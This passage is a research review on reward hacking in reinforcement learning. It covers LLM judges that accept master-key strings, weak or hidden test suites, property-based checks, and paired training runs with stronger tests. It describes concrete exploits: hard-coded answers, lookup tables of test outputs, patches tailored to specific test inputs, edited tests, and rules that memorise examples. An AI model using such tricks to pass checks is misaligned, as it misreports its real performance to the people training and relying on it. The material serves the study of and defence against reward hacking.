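Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose an explanation in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* for why attack tests predict training so poorly. An exploit can spread only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They define an exploit's exposure as the product of its production rate, its acceptance rate and the number of responses per training step, which was 256 in their runs.

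In one run, the policy initially produced "{" in 2.5% of its responses, and the judge accepted it 69% of the time. With 256 responses per step, that gives "{" an exposure of 256 × 0.025 × 0.69 = 4.4 rewarded responses per step. The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time, but the policy produced it so rarely that its exposure was only about 1.5. The policy adopted "{" first, at step 40. In all 12 main runs where gaming occurred, the first exploit adopted was the one with the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

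Lyu and colleagues also repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison using a smaller policy. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the original judge did so on 13%. On hard problems, the policy gamed the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one of three. Yet the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary responses (98% compared with 93%).

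Policies that had not been shown exploits never gamed the judge within 300 steps, and only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untouched policy matched any of the 14 kinds of exploit under study. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with exploits, about a quarter in the main runs. The experiments show which of several available exploits comes to dominate, but they don't measure how often a policy would find one unaided.

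All the gaming occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems the judges accepted about a fifth of responses, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the adjustment it would have received on easy problems.

Lyu and colleagues then tested patches by repeating four runs with one exploit blocked. In two, they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had been using a different one and took it up again. In the other two, they blocked the exploit the policy had used, and it switched to another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. This is direct evidence of relocation, although the policy always had alternatives because they had planted 14 exploits.

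One exploit can also replace another without any patch. In the run described above, "Thought process:" began to spread at step 50 and had displaced "{" by step 300. Once the first exploit makes up most of each group, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate. An exploit that the judge accepts more reliably then earns an above-average reward and spreads, if the policy still produces it.

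### Newer judges

The same audit included two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 85% of problems even though its prompt left out the question, so omitting the question isn't a dependable fix. It rejected almost everything else, but one accepted string is enough if the policy produces it. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. Lyu and colleagues did not train a policy against Qwen3.8-27B. Its exposure stayed below 0.17 even for the policies most likely to produce these two strings, and no exploit in the main runs had taken hold below 1.9.

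Frontier models also did well in a small check for *HandsOnAid* (2026), a project to build a first-aid assistant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 judged 45 control answers, with a reference answer for comparison. All four scored every control in the right range, including answers that sounded clear but didn't help. With so few controls, a judge could still have an error rate of several percent, and nobody trained a policy against these judges.

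The original master keys therefore seem to be a shrinking problem, but training can produce less obvious exploits. In agent training for *Gaia2* (2026), for example, the policy overwhelmed an LLM judge with increasingly complex code until the developers added a style check.

### Plausible answers and no reference

Without a reference answer, a judge has to decide whether a response looks right, and wrong answers can look right without being empty. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K questions and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The accepted wrong answers were short and tidy but contained arithmetic errors.

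Accuracy was low because the required format left little room for reasoning. Low accuracy allows a larger gap between the pass rate and accuracy, because the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the fraction of wrong answers. When the policy could reason at length and got 84% right, the gap was only 9 percentage points.

Stronger judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in training, accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 77% after. A panel of three judges from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, went from accepting 44% of wrong answers to 65%. When Zhou used the panel itself as the reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had found errors that all the judges shared, so adding judges made the reward stricter at first but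 didn't keep it accurate.

Zhou got the same inflation without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou selected one that the judge accepted. With a single program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true rate. With 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Some of this growth is expected, because a lenient judge will usually accept at least one of 16 attempts. But it means the policy's ordinary responses already included the exploits, and selection was enough to find them.

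Making the judge commit to its own answer did help. Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, because a wrong answer then passed only if the judge had made the same mistake. This is compatible with the finding that written reasoning can make judges accept more master keys, since those judges may have been comparing their own solution with the reference instead of the response. Zhou also trained the policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the response. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, although the policy's accuracy hardly changed.

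The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the GSM8K questions when it could reason, so it could have supplied most of the missing reference answers itself. On the coding problems, committing to a solution first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. It widened the gap from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

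## What hidden, expanded and property-based tests catch and miss

Tests run the policy's program, so a fluent but empty answer gets no reward, though some wrong programs still pass. Developers can hide the tests from the policy, add more of them, or check general properties of the output instead of fixed answers. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from auditing test suites and evaluating models that have finished training. It shows which errors a suite accepts and how often models make them, but not whether a policy trained against a better suite would find new errors that pass.

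### Hidden tests and held-out tests

A test hidden from the policy still affects its reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the established method as running each program against hidden tests and rewarding those that pass. Training therefore still reinforces any repeatable error that the tests miss.

Finding an exploit may take very little feedback. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic answers and for tool calls, which are structured requests a model uses to operate other software. A search drew responses from a fixed pool and used only their rewards as feedback. Within two attempts, it found a wrong response that the verifier accepted in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. A real policy might take far longer because the pool contained many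 exploits, but like the search, it would not need access to the verifier's code.

Held-out tests are not used to compute the reward. If a policy scores much better on the reward tests than on the held-out ones, the reward tests are accepting wrong programs. The comparison reveals this only if the held-out tests cover errors that the reward tests miss.

### The gap between visible and held-out scores

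*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares performance on visible and held-out tests across 30 programming tasks, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out query may require all three. The specification calls for these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

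The pressure to pass the tests in these experiments came from search, since no model was trained. Coding agents, including ones running GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, revised their programs over many steps using the visible test results, and a search procedure chose which version to develop further.

Agents' scores were nearly perfect on the visible tests but varied widely on the held-out tests. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the reference program's size (the paper's abstract gives 28). Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps widened.

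One run on a C compiler task shows how search can produce gaming. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. For another version, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected it for its higher visible score.

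Most of the large gaps had a more ordinary cause than deliberate exploits, which Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found were rare. In the database task, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns a query had created. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. They count any positive gap as reward hacking, but this program may just have been unfinished. In the compiler run, true performance collapsed as the visible score rose, whereas the database result doesn't show whether further work on the visible tests would have made the program better or worse.

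They also tried adding visible tests that combined features, keeping the held-out tests fixed. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed. The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points. A gap can also shrink because the new visible tests are harder to pass, even if the program is no better.

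The type of test matters as well as the number. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench, the same compiler later passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the failures came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so more tests of that kind would not have exposed the problem.

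### When a failed test is an honest mistake

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, in folders where the agents could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and reviewed suspicious programs by hand.

Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were clear reward hacks, such as hard-coded answers. Three used heuristics that worked only for some inputs, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Counting all 14 as gaming would have given twice the number of clear reward hacks.

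The held-out tests also missed some bad programs. Three heuristic solutions that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for one problem passed every test, because the tests covered the problem's possible inputs poorly. Gabor and colleagues had chosen the held-out tests at random from the original suite, so the visible and held-out tests had the same gaps. SpecBench avoids this by using a different kind of test for its held-out set than for its visible one.

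LLM judges did better than the held-out tests at telling these cases apart. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 made one. But the data included only 12 cases of misconduct. People reviewed every program that an automatic method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so these counts could miss a hack that fooled all the methods. Gabor and colleagues also expect larger codebases to be harder to judge. The judges only inspected finished work, and their verdicts were never used as a reward.

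*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task on which hacks and honest mistakes can't be confused. The model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target, for example using 2, 3 and 7 to make 13. It receives one file with the numbers and target and another with the test, and it can rewrite both. The reward depends on the test, but a separate check, never used in training, evaluates the answer against the original numbers. An honest wrong answer fails both checks. If a response passes the test but fails the separate check, the model must have changed the problem or the test.

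Most programming tasks offer no such guarantee. In their HumanEval experiments, Khalifa and colleagues showed the model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They warn that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't enough to establish reward hacking, because ordinary bugs and incomplete solutions have the same effect. The sort-based program for the second-largest task could simply be a failed attempt to handle duplicates correctly. They therefore used GPT-5-nano to look for answers copied from the visible tests and for programs that return a constant. By this measure, the share of hacks among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that passed the visible tests rose from 4% before any training on the number task to 41% afterwards.

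Their results also show that a weak check can do damage before reinforcement learning begins. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning on the number task, only two learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, selected because they passed the hackable test. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, hacked in 96% of its responses after both stages. When they used a strong check to remove the hacks from the fine-tuning data, the model never learned to produce the exploit, and hacking stayed near zero even though the reward still came from the same hackable test.

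### How many tests accept a wrong fix

The tasks used to train coding agents often come from real software projects, where the agent must fix a reported bug and is graded with the project's own tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked how often wrong fixes pass such tests. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is a benchmark rather than a training set but is built in the same way. A language model tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the project's own fix and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently on any of the inputs tried.

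| What Rajan checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 could hack | 22.4% of 49 |
| Benchmark tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack | 57.8% of 49, averaged over three runs |
| The same, without showing the model part of the correct fix | 32.0% of 49 |
| Training tasks from R2E-Gym that Claude Sonnet 4 could hack | 2 to 4 of 16 |
| Accepted patches in SWE-smith's training data judged wrong | 6.9% of 873 |
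| Accepted patches in R2E-Gym's training data judged wrong | 5.4% of 485 |
| Accepted patches in Open-SWE-Traces judged wrong | 2.3% of 384 |

The first four rows show how many tasks a model can hack when it tries to. A stronger attacker more than doubled the rate on the same tests, so a suite that looks safe today may fail against a better policy. The last three rows describe agents that were trying to solve the task, and their accepted patches were wrong much less often. Reinforcement learning could move a policy from trying to solve tasks towards trying to hack them if it reinforces wrong patches that pass.

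These rates depend heavily on what counts as wrong. In SWE-smith's data, 19.4% of the 873 patches behaved differently from the reference fix on an input that the bug report described. A model reviewed these differences and judged about a third of them to be real errors and most of the rest harmless, such as results in a different order. The real errors included a patch that worked only for the exact file path in the test, and one that checked for the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. No person checked these verdicts, but a second model confirmed 56 of the 60 errors and marked 32 more patches as wrong.

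A count of passing exploits can also be too high, because some of them may be correct fixes. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to have hacked 14 tasks, but on three of them only the correct fix passed. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not see any of the correct fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix. Fixing a small bug may be the shortest way to pass the tests.

Rajan did not test whether such weak suites harm a policy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training on original and strengthened suites and found a difference of only 0.20 percentage points on held-out problems.

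### Repairs that don't work

The obvious response to an exploit is to add a test that rejects it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests and had a judge decide whether each one blocked its target exploit. A useful test must accept the correct fix and reject the exploit, and running the test on each shows whether it does.

Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the correct fix, 65 rejected it. Adding such a test to the training reward would punish the policy for solving the task. Across four versions of the procedure, the judge declared an exploit blocked in 61 cases that running the tests could settle, and it was wrong in 30 of them. In 14 of those 30, the new test rejected the correct fix, and in the other 16 it accepted both the fix and the exploit. In the version that relied on the judge alone, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but only one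 was.

Running every new test on both the correct patch and the wrong one works much better. A later version of the procedure that required this produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data. But a test that separates one correct patch from one wrong patch may still reject other correct patches or accept the next exploit. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks before V2 came out, and Rajan's attacker still hacked 23 of the 100 V2 tasks it tried. One of its patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

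### The cost of stricter tests

More tests can reject more correct programs as well as more wrong ones. Chambon and colleagues measured both effects on contest problems with many human submissions labelled correct or wrong. They had a language model write programs to generate new inputs, and used the answers that supposedly correct submissions agreed on as the expected outputs.

On one problem, the new tests cut the share of wrong submissions that passed from 20.28% to 3.00%, but they also cut the share of correct submissions that passed from 100% to 80.52%. Over 257 problems, before the team removed the faulty new tests, the average pass rate fell from 8.27% to 2.11% for wrong submissions and from 99.99% to 89.98% for correct ones.

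The expanded tests scored slightly worse than the original tests on Youden's index (J), 0.88 compared with 0.92. They may still be the better reward, because J weights both kinds of error equally, while repeatable false positives can do more harm in training than false negatives.

The measured loss of correct submissions also overstates the real loss. On one problem, the pass rate of supposedly correct submissions fell by 7.33 points because a valid new test exposed real bugs in them. On other problems, the new tests were at fault, with inputs that broke the problem's rules or made correct programs run out of time. Chambon and colleagues removed the tests that failed too many correct submissions, then dropped any problem whose remaining tests still rejected more than a quarter of the correct submissions or accepted more than 5% of the wrong ones. They kept the problem with the 80.52% pass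 rate because discarding every problem like it would leave mainly easy problems whose original tests were already adequate.

A test that rejects correct answers can also encourage gaming. Nine of the problems in EvilGenie had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several valid outputs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems and on one of the other 145. Nine problems is a small sample, but the result makes sense, because copying the expected output is the only way to earn the reward when no genuine solution can pass.

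Ray replayed 100 responses to arithmetic questions through two existing checkers and found another hidden drawback of strict checking. One checker accepted ten of the 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right value without giving it as the final answer. The stricter checker accepted none of them, and both accepted all 40 correct responses. But the stricter one could parse only 76 responses, compared with 90 for the other. This didn't cause it to reject any correct responses here, but a policy that wrote correct answers in an unsupported format would earn no reward. In an extreme case, a checker for tool calls accepted no wrong responses because it couldn't parse any responses.

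### Checking properties over generated inputs

Suppose a property-based check runs a sorting program on many generated lists and requires only that each output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is never out of order. Gabor and colleagues recount that GenProg, an early system that repaired programs by simulated evolution, produced a program that returned an empty list when its sorting test checked only the order.

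Requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input closes this exploit. The check must count repeated elements, since otherwise a program could turn (3, 1, 3) into (1, 3). With repeats counted, each input has only one acceptable output, so the two properties define sorting completely.

A wrong program can now pass only if the generated lists fail to trigger its error. A lookup table helps little when the lists change every time, but rare errors can go undetected. If a program fails on one list in 1,000, checking 100 random lists will miss the error 90% of the time. During training, that program would receive almost as much reward as a correct one. Checking 3,000 lists would reduce the chance of missing the error to 5%.

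For most tasks, nobody can list properties that leave only one acceptable output. In Ray's test, a tool-call verifier that checked only for the required fields accepted 87% of 500 wrong responses. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 75%, and checking the values reduced it to 37%. Rejecting extra fields and then duplicate fields reduced it to 25% and 12%, and requiring the response to contain nothing except the tool call reduced it to zero. These percentages depend on how many wrong responses of each kind Ray generated, so they don't show which gap a policy would find first. But every version before the last still left an exploit that a policy could move to.

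Language models can help write the properties, but *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of software testing, reports that they rarely get the boundaries right without substantial extra context. Even a slight error in a boundary can make a property accept wrong programs or reject correct ones.

### Renaming the objects in a problem

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses a property that applies to a whole class of reasoning problems. The model sees descriptions of several trains, some travelling east and some west, and must find a rule that explains the difference. A correct rule might be "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train, so it also accepts a list such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east".

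The stronger check renames all the trains and cars but leaves their colours and other attributes unchanged. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but the list fails because no train is named train 0 any more. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check but fails the renamed version.

On 1,000 problems, GPT-5-nano took 368 shortcuts and GPT-5 took four. Models trained without RLVR took none. Giving GPT-5-mini more time to reason raised its count from zero to 32 and then to more than 80, mostly on the hardest problems. The OLMo models give a closer comparison, because version 3.1 of the 32-billion-parameter model had more of the same kind of training as version 3. Version 3 took no shortcuts, and version 3.1 took 13. Some of GPT-5's shortcuts looked like general rules but referred to particular cars by name, so a reader could easily mistake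 them for real solutions.

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only which check supplied the reward. With the ordinary check, both scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

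This is good evidence that the stronger verifier removed the original exploit. It can't rule out relocation, because the second run used the renamed check both as the reward and to measure success. Renaming doesn't change the trains' attributes, so a policy could still memorise the examples with a rule that describes each eastbound train in full, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car and a short blue car, or if it has two long green cars". This rule would pass both checks without capturing the general rule. Testing the policy's rules on new trains would reveal this exploit, but Helff and colleagues report no such test for their trained policies.

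Few other published training runs use property-based checks as the reward. Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to use unfamiliar software libraries, giving the highest reward to programs that passed automatically generated property tests. The model solved 61.4% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 52.7% after ordinary GRPO. That comparison is between training methods, so it doesn't show whether property tests lead to less gaming than fixed ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) takes its reward from formal verification tools, which prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. A proof removes the risk that random inputs miss a rare error, but a sorting specification that required only ascending order would still accept a program that always returns an empty list.

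## Training the same model on weaker and stronger test suites

An audit can show that a test suite accepts wrong programs, but measuring how much harm this does requires training the same model twice and changing only the tests that supply the reward. Two experiments from 2026 did this for code and got different results. Training on the weaker tests made almost no difference to performance on new problems in one experiment and lowered it by several points in the other.

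### Short problems, small effect

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The weak verifier was MBPP's own tests, about three per problem. The strong verifier replaced those with about 105 tests per problem generated by EvalPlus. Zhang trained the model five times with each verifier, using different random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO per run. Only the tests differed between the two sets of runs.

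During training, the reward averaged 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the stronger ones. Zhang then scored both sets of policies with EvalPlus tests on 292 new problems. The policies trained on the stronger tests led by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence bound on that lead was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set before the experiment for an acceptable difference. The weak tests made training look more successful than it was but did little measurable harm to the policies.

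However, training improved both sets of policies by only about two points on the new problems, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. The runs were also short. The totals in the paper work out to 16 programs per step, so each run returned to a given problem only about three times, which gave the policy few chances to learn an exploit.

### Where the extra reward went

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. Some programs passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. Zhang calls these false positives, but the stronger tests wrongly rejected some of them, so "disputed programs" is a more accurate name.

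This small audit predicted quite well which problems would reward disputed programs during training. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly, and it was 0.79 after adjusting for problem difficulty. On the 77 problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The audit missed 74 problems on which training produced disputed programs, because 16 samples are too few to reveal rarer errors.

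The audit was much worse at predicting harm. On the 47 new MBPP problems that it flagged, the policies trained on the stronger tests led by 1.60 points, while on the other 81 there was almost no difference. But five problems accounted for 60% of that lead, and the difference reversed when Zhang repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 disputed programs that earned a reward in the Qwen runs. About 48% were truly wrong, with a confidence interval from 36% to 61%. The estimate fell from 69% as Zhang found more reasons to excuse a program. The share was 45% in the DeepSeek runs and 63% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, whose programs Zhang audited less thoroughly.

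Many of the other disputed programs failed because the stronger tests were faulty. In one problem, the program must return the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. EvalPlus had generated the expected answers by running a reference solution that contained a bug, so the expected answer for "Aaa" was 0 instead of 1. Of the 102 stronger tests for that problem, 48 had a wrong expected answer. The experiment therefore compared a lenient suite with a stricter one that contained errors. Only about 7% of the programs that the lenient suite rewarded were actually wrong.

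### Selection or learned exploitation

A weak test suite can reward wrong programs in two ways. It may simply let through mistakes that the model already makes, which Zhang calls selection, or training may make those mistakes more common, which is learned exploitation. Only learned exploitation can make reward rise through false positives, so whether these runs involved gaming depends on whether it occurred.

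Zhang's evidence favours selection. Disputed programs made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. In the DeepSeek runs, their share fell slightly. A search for hard-coded answers and similar tricks found none. On one problem that kept producing disputed programs, all 55 of the truly wrong ones were different, so the policy had not settled on a single program, although different programs can still contain the same mistake.

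In the most direct test, Zhang picked 11 problems on which disputed programs tended to produce a characteristic wrong output, and sampled new programs from the three models as they were before training. On nine of the 11, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' disputed programs as among those of the trained policies. Other ways of averaging the models give seven or ten. This comparison shows that the models already made these kinds of errors before training. The evidence that the errors didn't become more frequent is that their share stayed flat during training.

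The errors didn't spread, which is a little surprising because some updates pushed towards them. In 11.9% of the groups where anything passed, every passing program was disputed, so the whole positive adjustment went to them. Moya and colleagues' theory suggests that an exploit should spread on problems where it is more common than the correct answer. Three visits per problem may have been too few for this to show. The variety of the wrong programs may also have mattered, since there was no single exploit to reinforce.

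Zhang tested the first possibility by specifying in advance what would count as growth, then training the DeepSeek and Llama models again for 800 steps, with three new runs per suite. None of the criteria were met. The main measure was the share of groups in which only disputed programs passed. For both models, its average trend was at most 0.01 percentage points per 100 steps in either direction. Meanwhile, the share of programs that passed both suites kept rising.

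The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek, where the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 3.4 points over the whole run. For Llama, it would have missed a rise of four points about 63% of the time. The longer runs also used the same 250 problems, and the models still trained on each one only about six times. Selection is the best explanation for what these small models did on these problems, but the experiment doesn't show what a more capable model would do with more training.

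### Bug fixes that pass without fixing the bug

The second experiment used much longer tasks, in which a coding agent repairs a reported bug in a real software project. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 21,099 of these tasks from three public collections and kept 17,861 on which the project's tests failed before the official fix and passed after it.

This is the usual way to validate such tasks, but it runs the tests on only two versions of the code. To see what other code would pass, Liu and colleagues gave each task to an agent running Qwen3.8-27B. The agent wrote wrong patches that a programmer might write after reading only the bug report, then scored them the same way as in training. On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch earned full reward.

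One task, from the Python image library Pillow, concerned a function that should invert every pixel in a black-and-white image. The only test that affected the reward called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

The agent also tried correct patches that differed from the official fix. On 3,143 tasks, or 17.6%, the tests were too strict and rejected a correct fix. In one of these tasks, the bug report was about an option missing from a program's help text. The test required the function that prints the text to also return it, which was not in the report.

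Running the tests shows whether a patch earns a reward, but the agent decided whether each patch was correct, and nobody independently reran its experiments. The 30% could also be too low, because the audit may have missed wrong patches that pass. Even so, the audit covers far more tasks than Rajan's main sample of 49.

### The paired runs

Liu and colleagues kept the 5,351 tasks with lenient tests and had the same model strengthen those tests. The new tests had to pass with the official fix and fail on the buggy code. To keep the tests from becoming too strict, they also told the model to require only behaviour that followed from the bug report or from how the software already worked. The model typically added about 30 lines of test code per task.

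For instance, one patch was for a tool that runs commands on code examples in documentation. The patch searched folders only for files ending in ".md" or ".rst" and ignored the user's settings. It passed the original tests but failed the new ones, which included a custom file ending.

This procedure produced strengthened tests for 4,909 tasks, of which 4,889 were usable for training. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on these tasks. They used the original tests to reward one copy and the strengthened tests to reward the other. Neither copy had internet access or could see the project's later history, so neither could look up the official fix.

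The policy trained on the strengthened tests scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every step where both policies had a score. It solved 59.1% of the problems at step 200, while the policy trained on the original, more lenient tests never exceeded 55.5% through step 350. The untrained model solved about 47%, so training on the original tests still produced roughly two-thirds of the improvement that the strengthened tests did.

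It is hard to judge how much of the 3.6-point lead is noise. Liu and colleagues used one seed for most of their comparisons, and elsewhere in the paper they treat differences below about 2 points as ordinary variation between runs. The lead is larger than that and held across checkpoints. But all the checkpoints come from the same two runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than repeating the experiment would be.

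Another source of uncertainty is that some of the strengthened test suites may still accept the wrong patch that exposed the old tests. Nobody had required the new tests to reject that patch when the policies were trained. Liu and colleagues added this requirement later and have applied it to only 20 tasks. Suites that still accept the patch would make the two runs more alike, so they can't explain the lead.

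### Fewer tasks mastered, better results

A task counted as mastered, and was dropped from training, once all eight attempts in a group had passed. By step 250, the policy trained with the original tests had mastered 40.9% of its tasks, and the policy trained with the strengthened tests had mastered 29.0%. Even so, the policy trained with the strengthened tests was better at fixing new bugs.

The difference of 11.9 points doesn't measure the share of tasks on which mastery was false, because by step 250 the two policies had learned from different rewards and were writing different patches. Liu and colleagues treat it as that share in their main text, but are more careful in their appendix. Running the first policy's patches through the strengthened tests would have measured its false successes directly, but the comparison didn't include this.

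Because training drops tasks, lenient tests can end practice on a task before the policy has learned to solve it, in addition to reinforcing wrong patches. The strengthened tests may therefore have helped partly by giving the policy more practice on useful tasks.

A second comparison shows that the number of mastered tasks is a poor guide to test quality. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 7,500 tasks that had passed their audit, some with a rewritten bug report, and another on 7,500 tasks, most of which had failed it. The first copy scored higher on new problems at all five steps they compared. This time it had also mastered more of its tasks, 35.3% compared with 23.8%. In many of the tasks that failed the audit, the tests rejected correct fixes or the bug report left out something the tests required, so a model may never master those tasks by solving them properly.

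### A sudden fall in accuracy

Neither paired experiment showed a collapse under the weaker tests, but an earlier, less controlled experiment did. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on competitive programming problems, choosing tests that covered difficult edge cases. In a side experiment, they mixed in problems with weaker tests, including some from the training set of DeepCoder, another open model. Accuracy on the test set suddenly dropped partway through training.

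They suspect that the policy had learned to ignore edge cases or to write brute-force programs that were too slow for the stronger tests. That is plausible, but they didn't examine the policy's programs to confirm it. Adding the new problems changed both what the policy practised on and how strictly its answers were checked. In a separate run, they added problems whose tests were unverified or rejected the official solution, and accuracy levelled off early but didn't collapse.

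Accuracy can also fall in a way that looks just like the onset of gaming but has nothing to do with it. In a longer run in *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the 7,500 audited tasks. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 64.2% at step 250 and fell by 8.6 points over the next 200 steps, while the reported training reward fell by only about 3% of its value.

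But the reported reward counted every mastered task as solved for the rest of the run, even though the policy no longer practised it. Liu and colleagues reran the policy on 900 mastered tasks with the same tests, and its average reward fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to about 0.85 at step 500. The policy was forgetting what it had learned. If it had been getting better at gaming the tests, its reward on these tasks should have held steady or risen. A 9-billion-parameter model trained the same way forgot almost nothing.

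The drop in accuracy that Chen and colleagues report may have been caused by gaming, but the accuracy curve can't establish that. To distinguish gaming from other causes, they would have needed to run the policy's accepted programs from before and after the drop through stronger tests.

### Why the paired experiments differ

The experiments differed in much more than the size of the model.

| | Zhang | Liu and colleagues |
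|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Typical task | Write one short function | Fix a bug in a software project, in up to 100 turns |
| Training tasks flagged as having lenient tests | 77 of 250 | All 4,889 |
| Attempts per training step | 16 | 128 |
| Improvement on new problems | About 2 points with either suite | About 8 points with the original tests, 12 with the strengthened ones |
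| Lead from stronger tests | 0.20 points | At least 3.6 points at step 200 |

The share of tasks with lenient tests may matter most. Liu and colleagues trained only on tasks where their audit had found a wrong patch that passed the tests. Most of the problems in Zhang's study had no known weakness in their tests, and about half of the disputed programs weren't wrong. The *Arctic-SWE* result therefore estimates the benefit of repairing bad tests, which is probably larger than the benefit for an ordinary mixture of tasks.

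Longer tasks also leave more room for exploitation. A short function either handles its inputs correctly or doesn't, while a bug in a large project allows many partial fixes, such as one that covers only the example in the bug report. This fits the SpecBench results, where the gap between visible and held-out scores tended to grow with program size.

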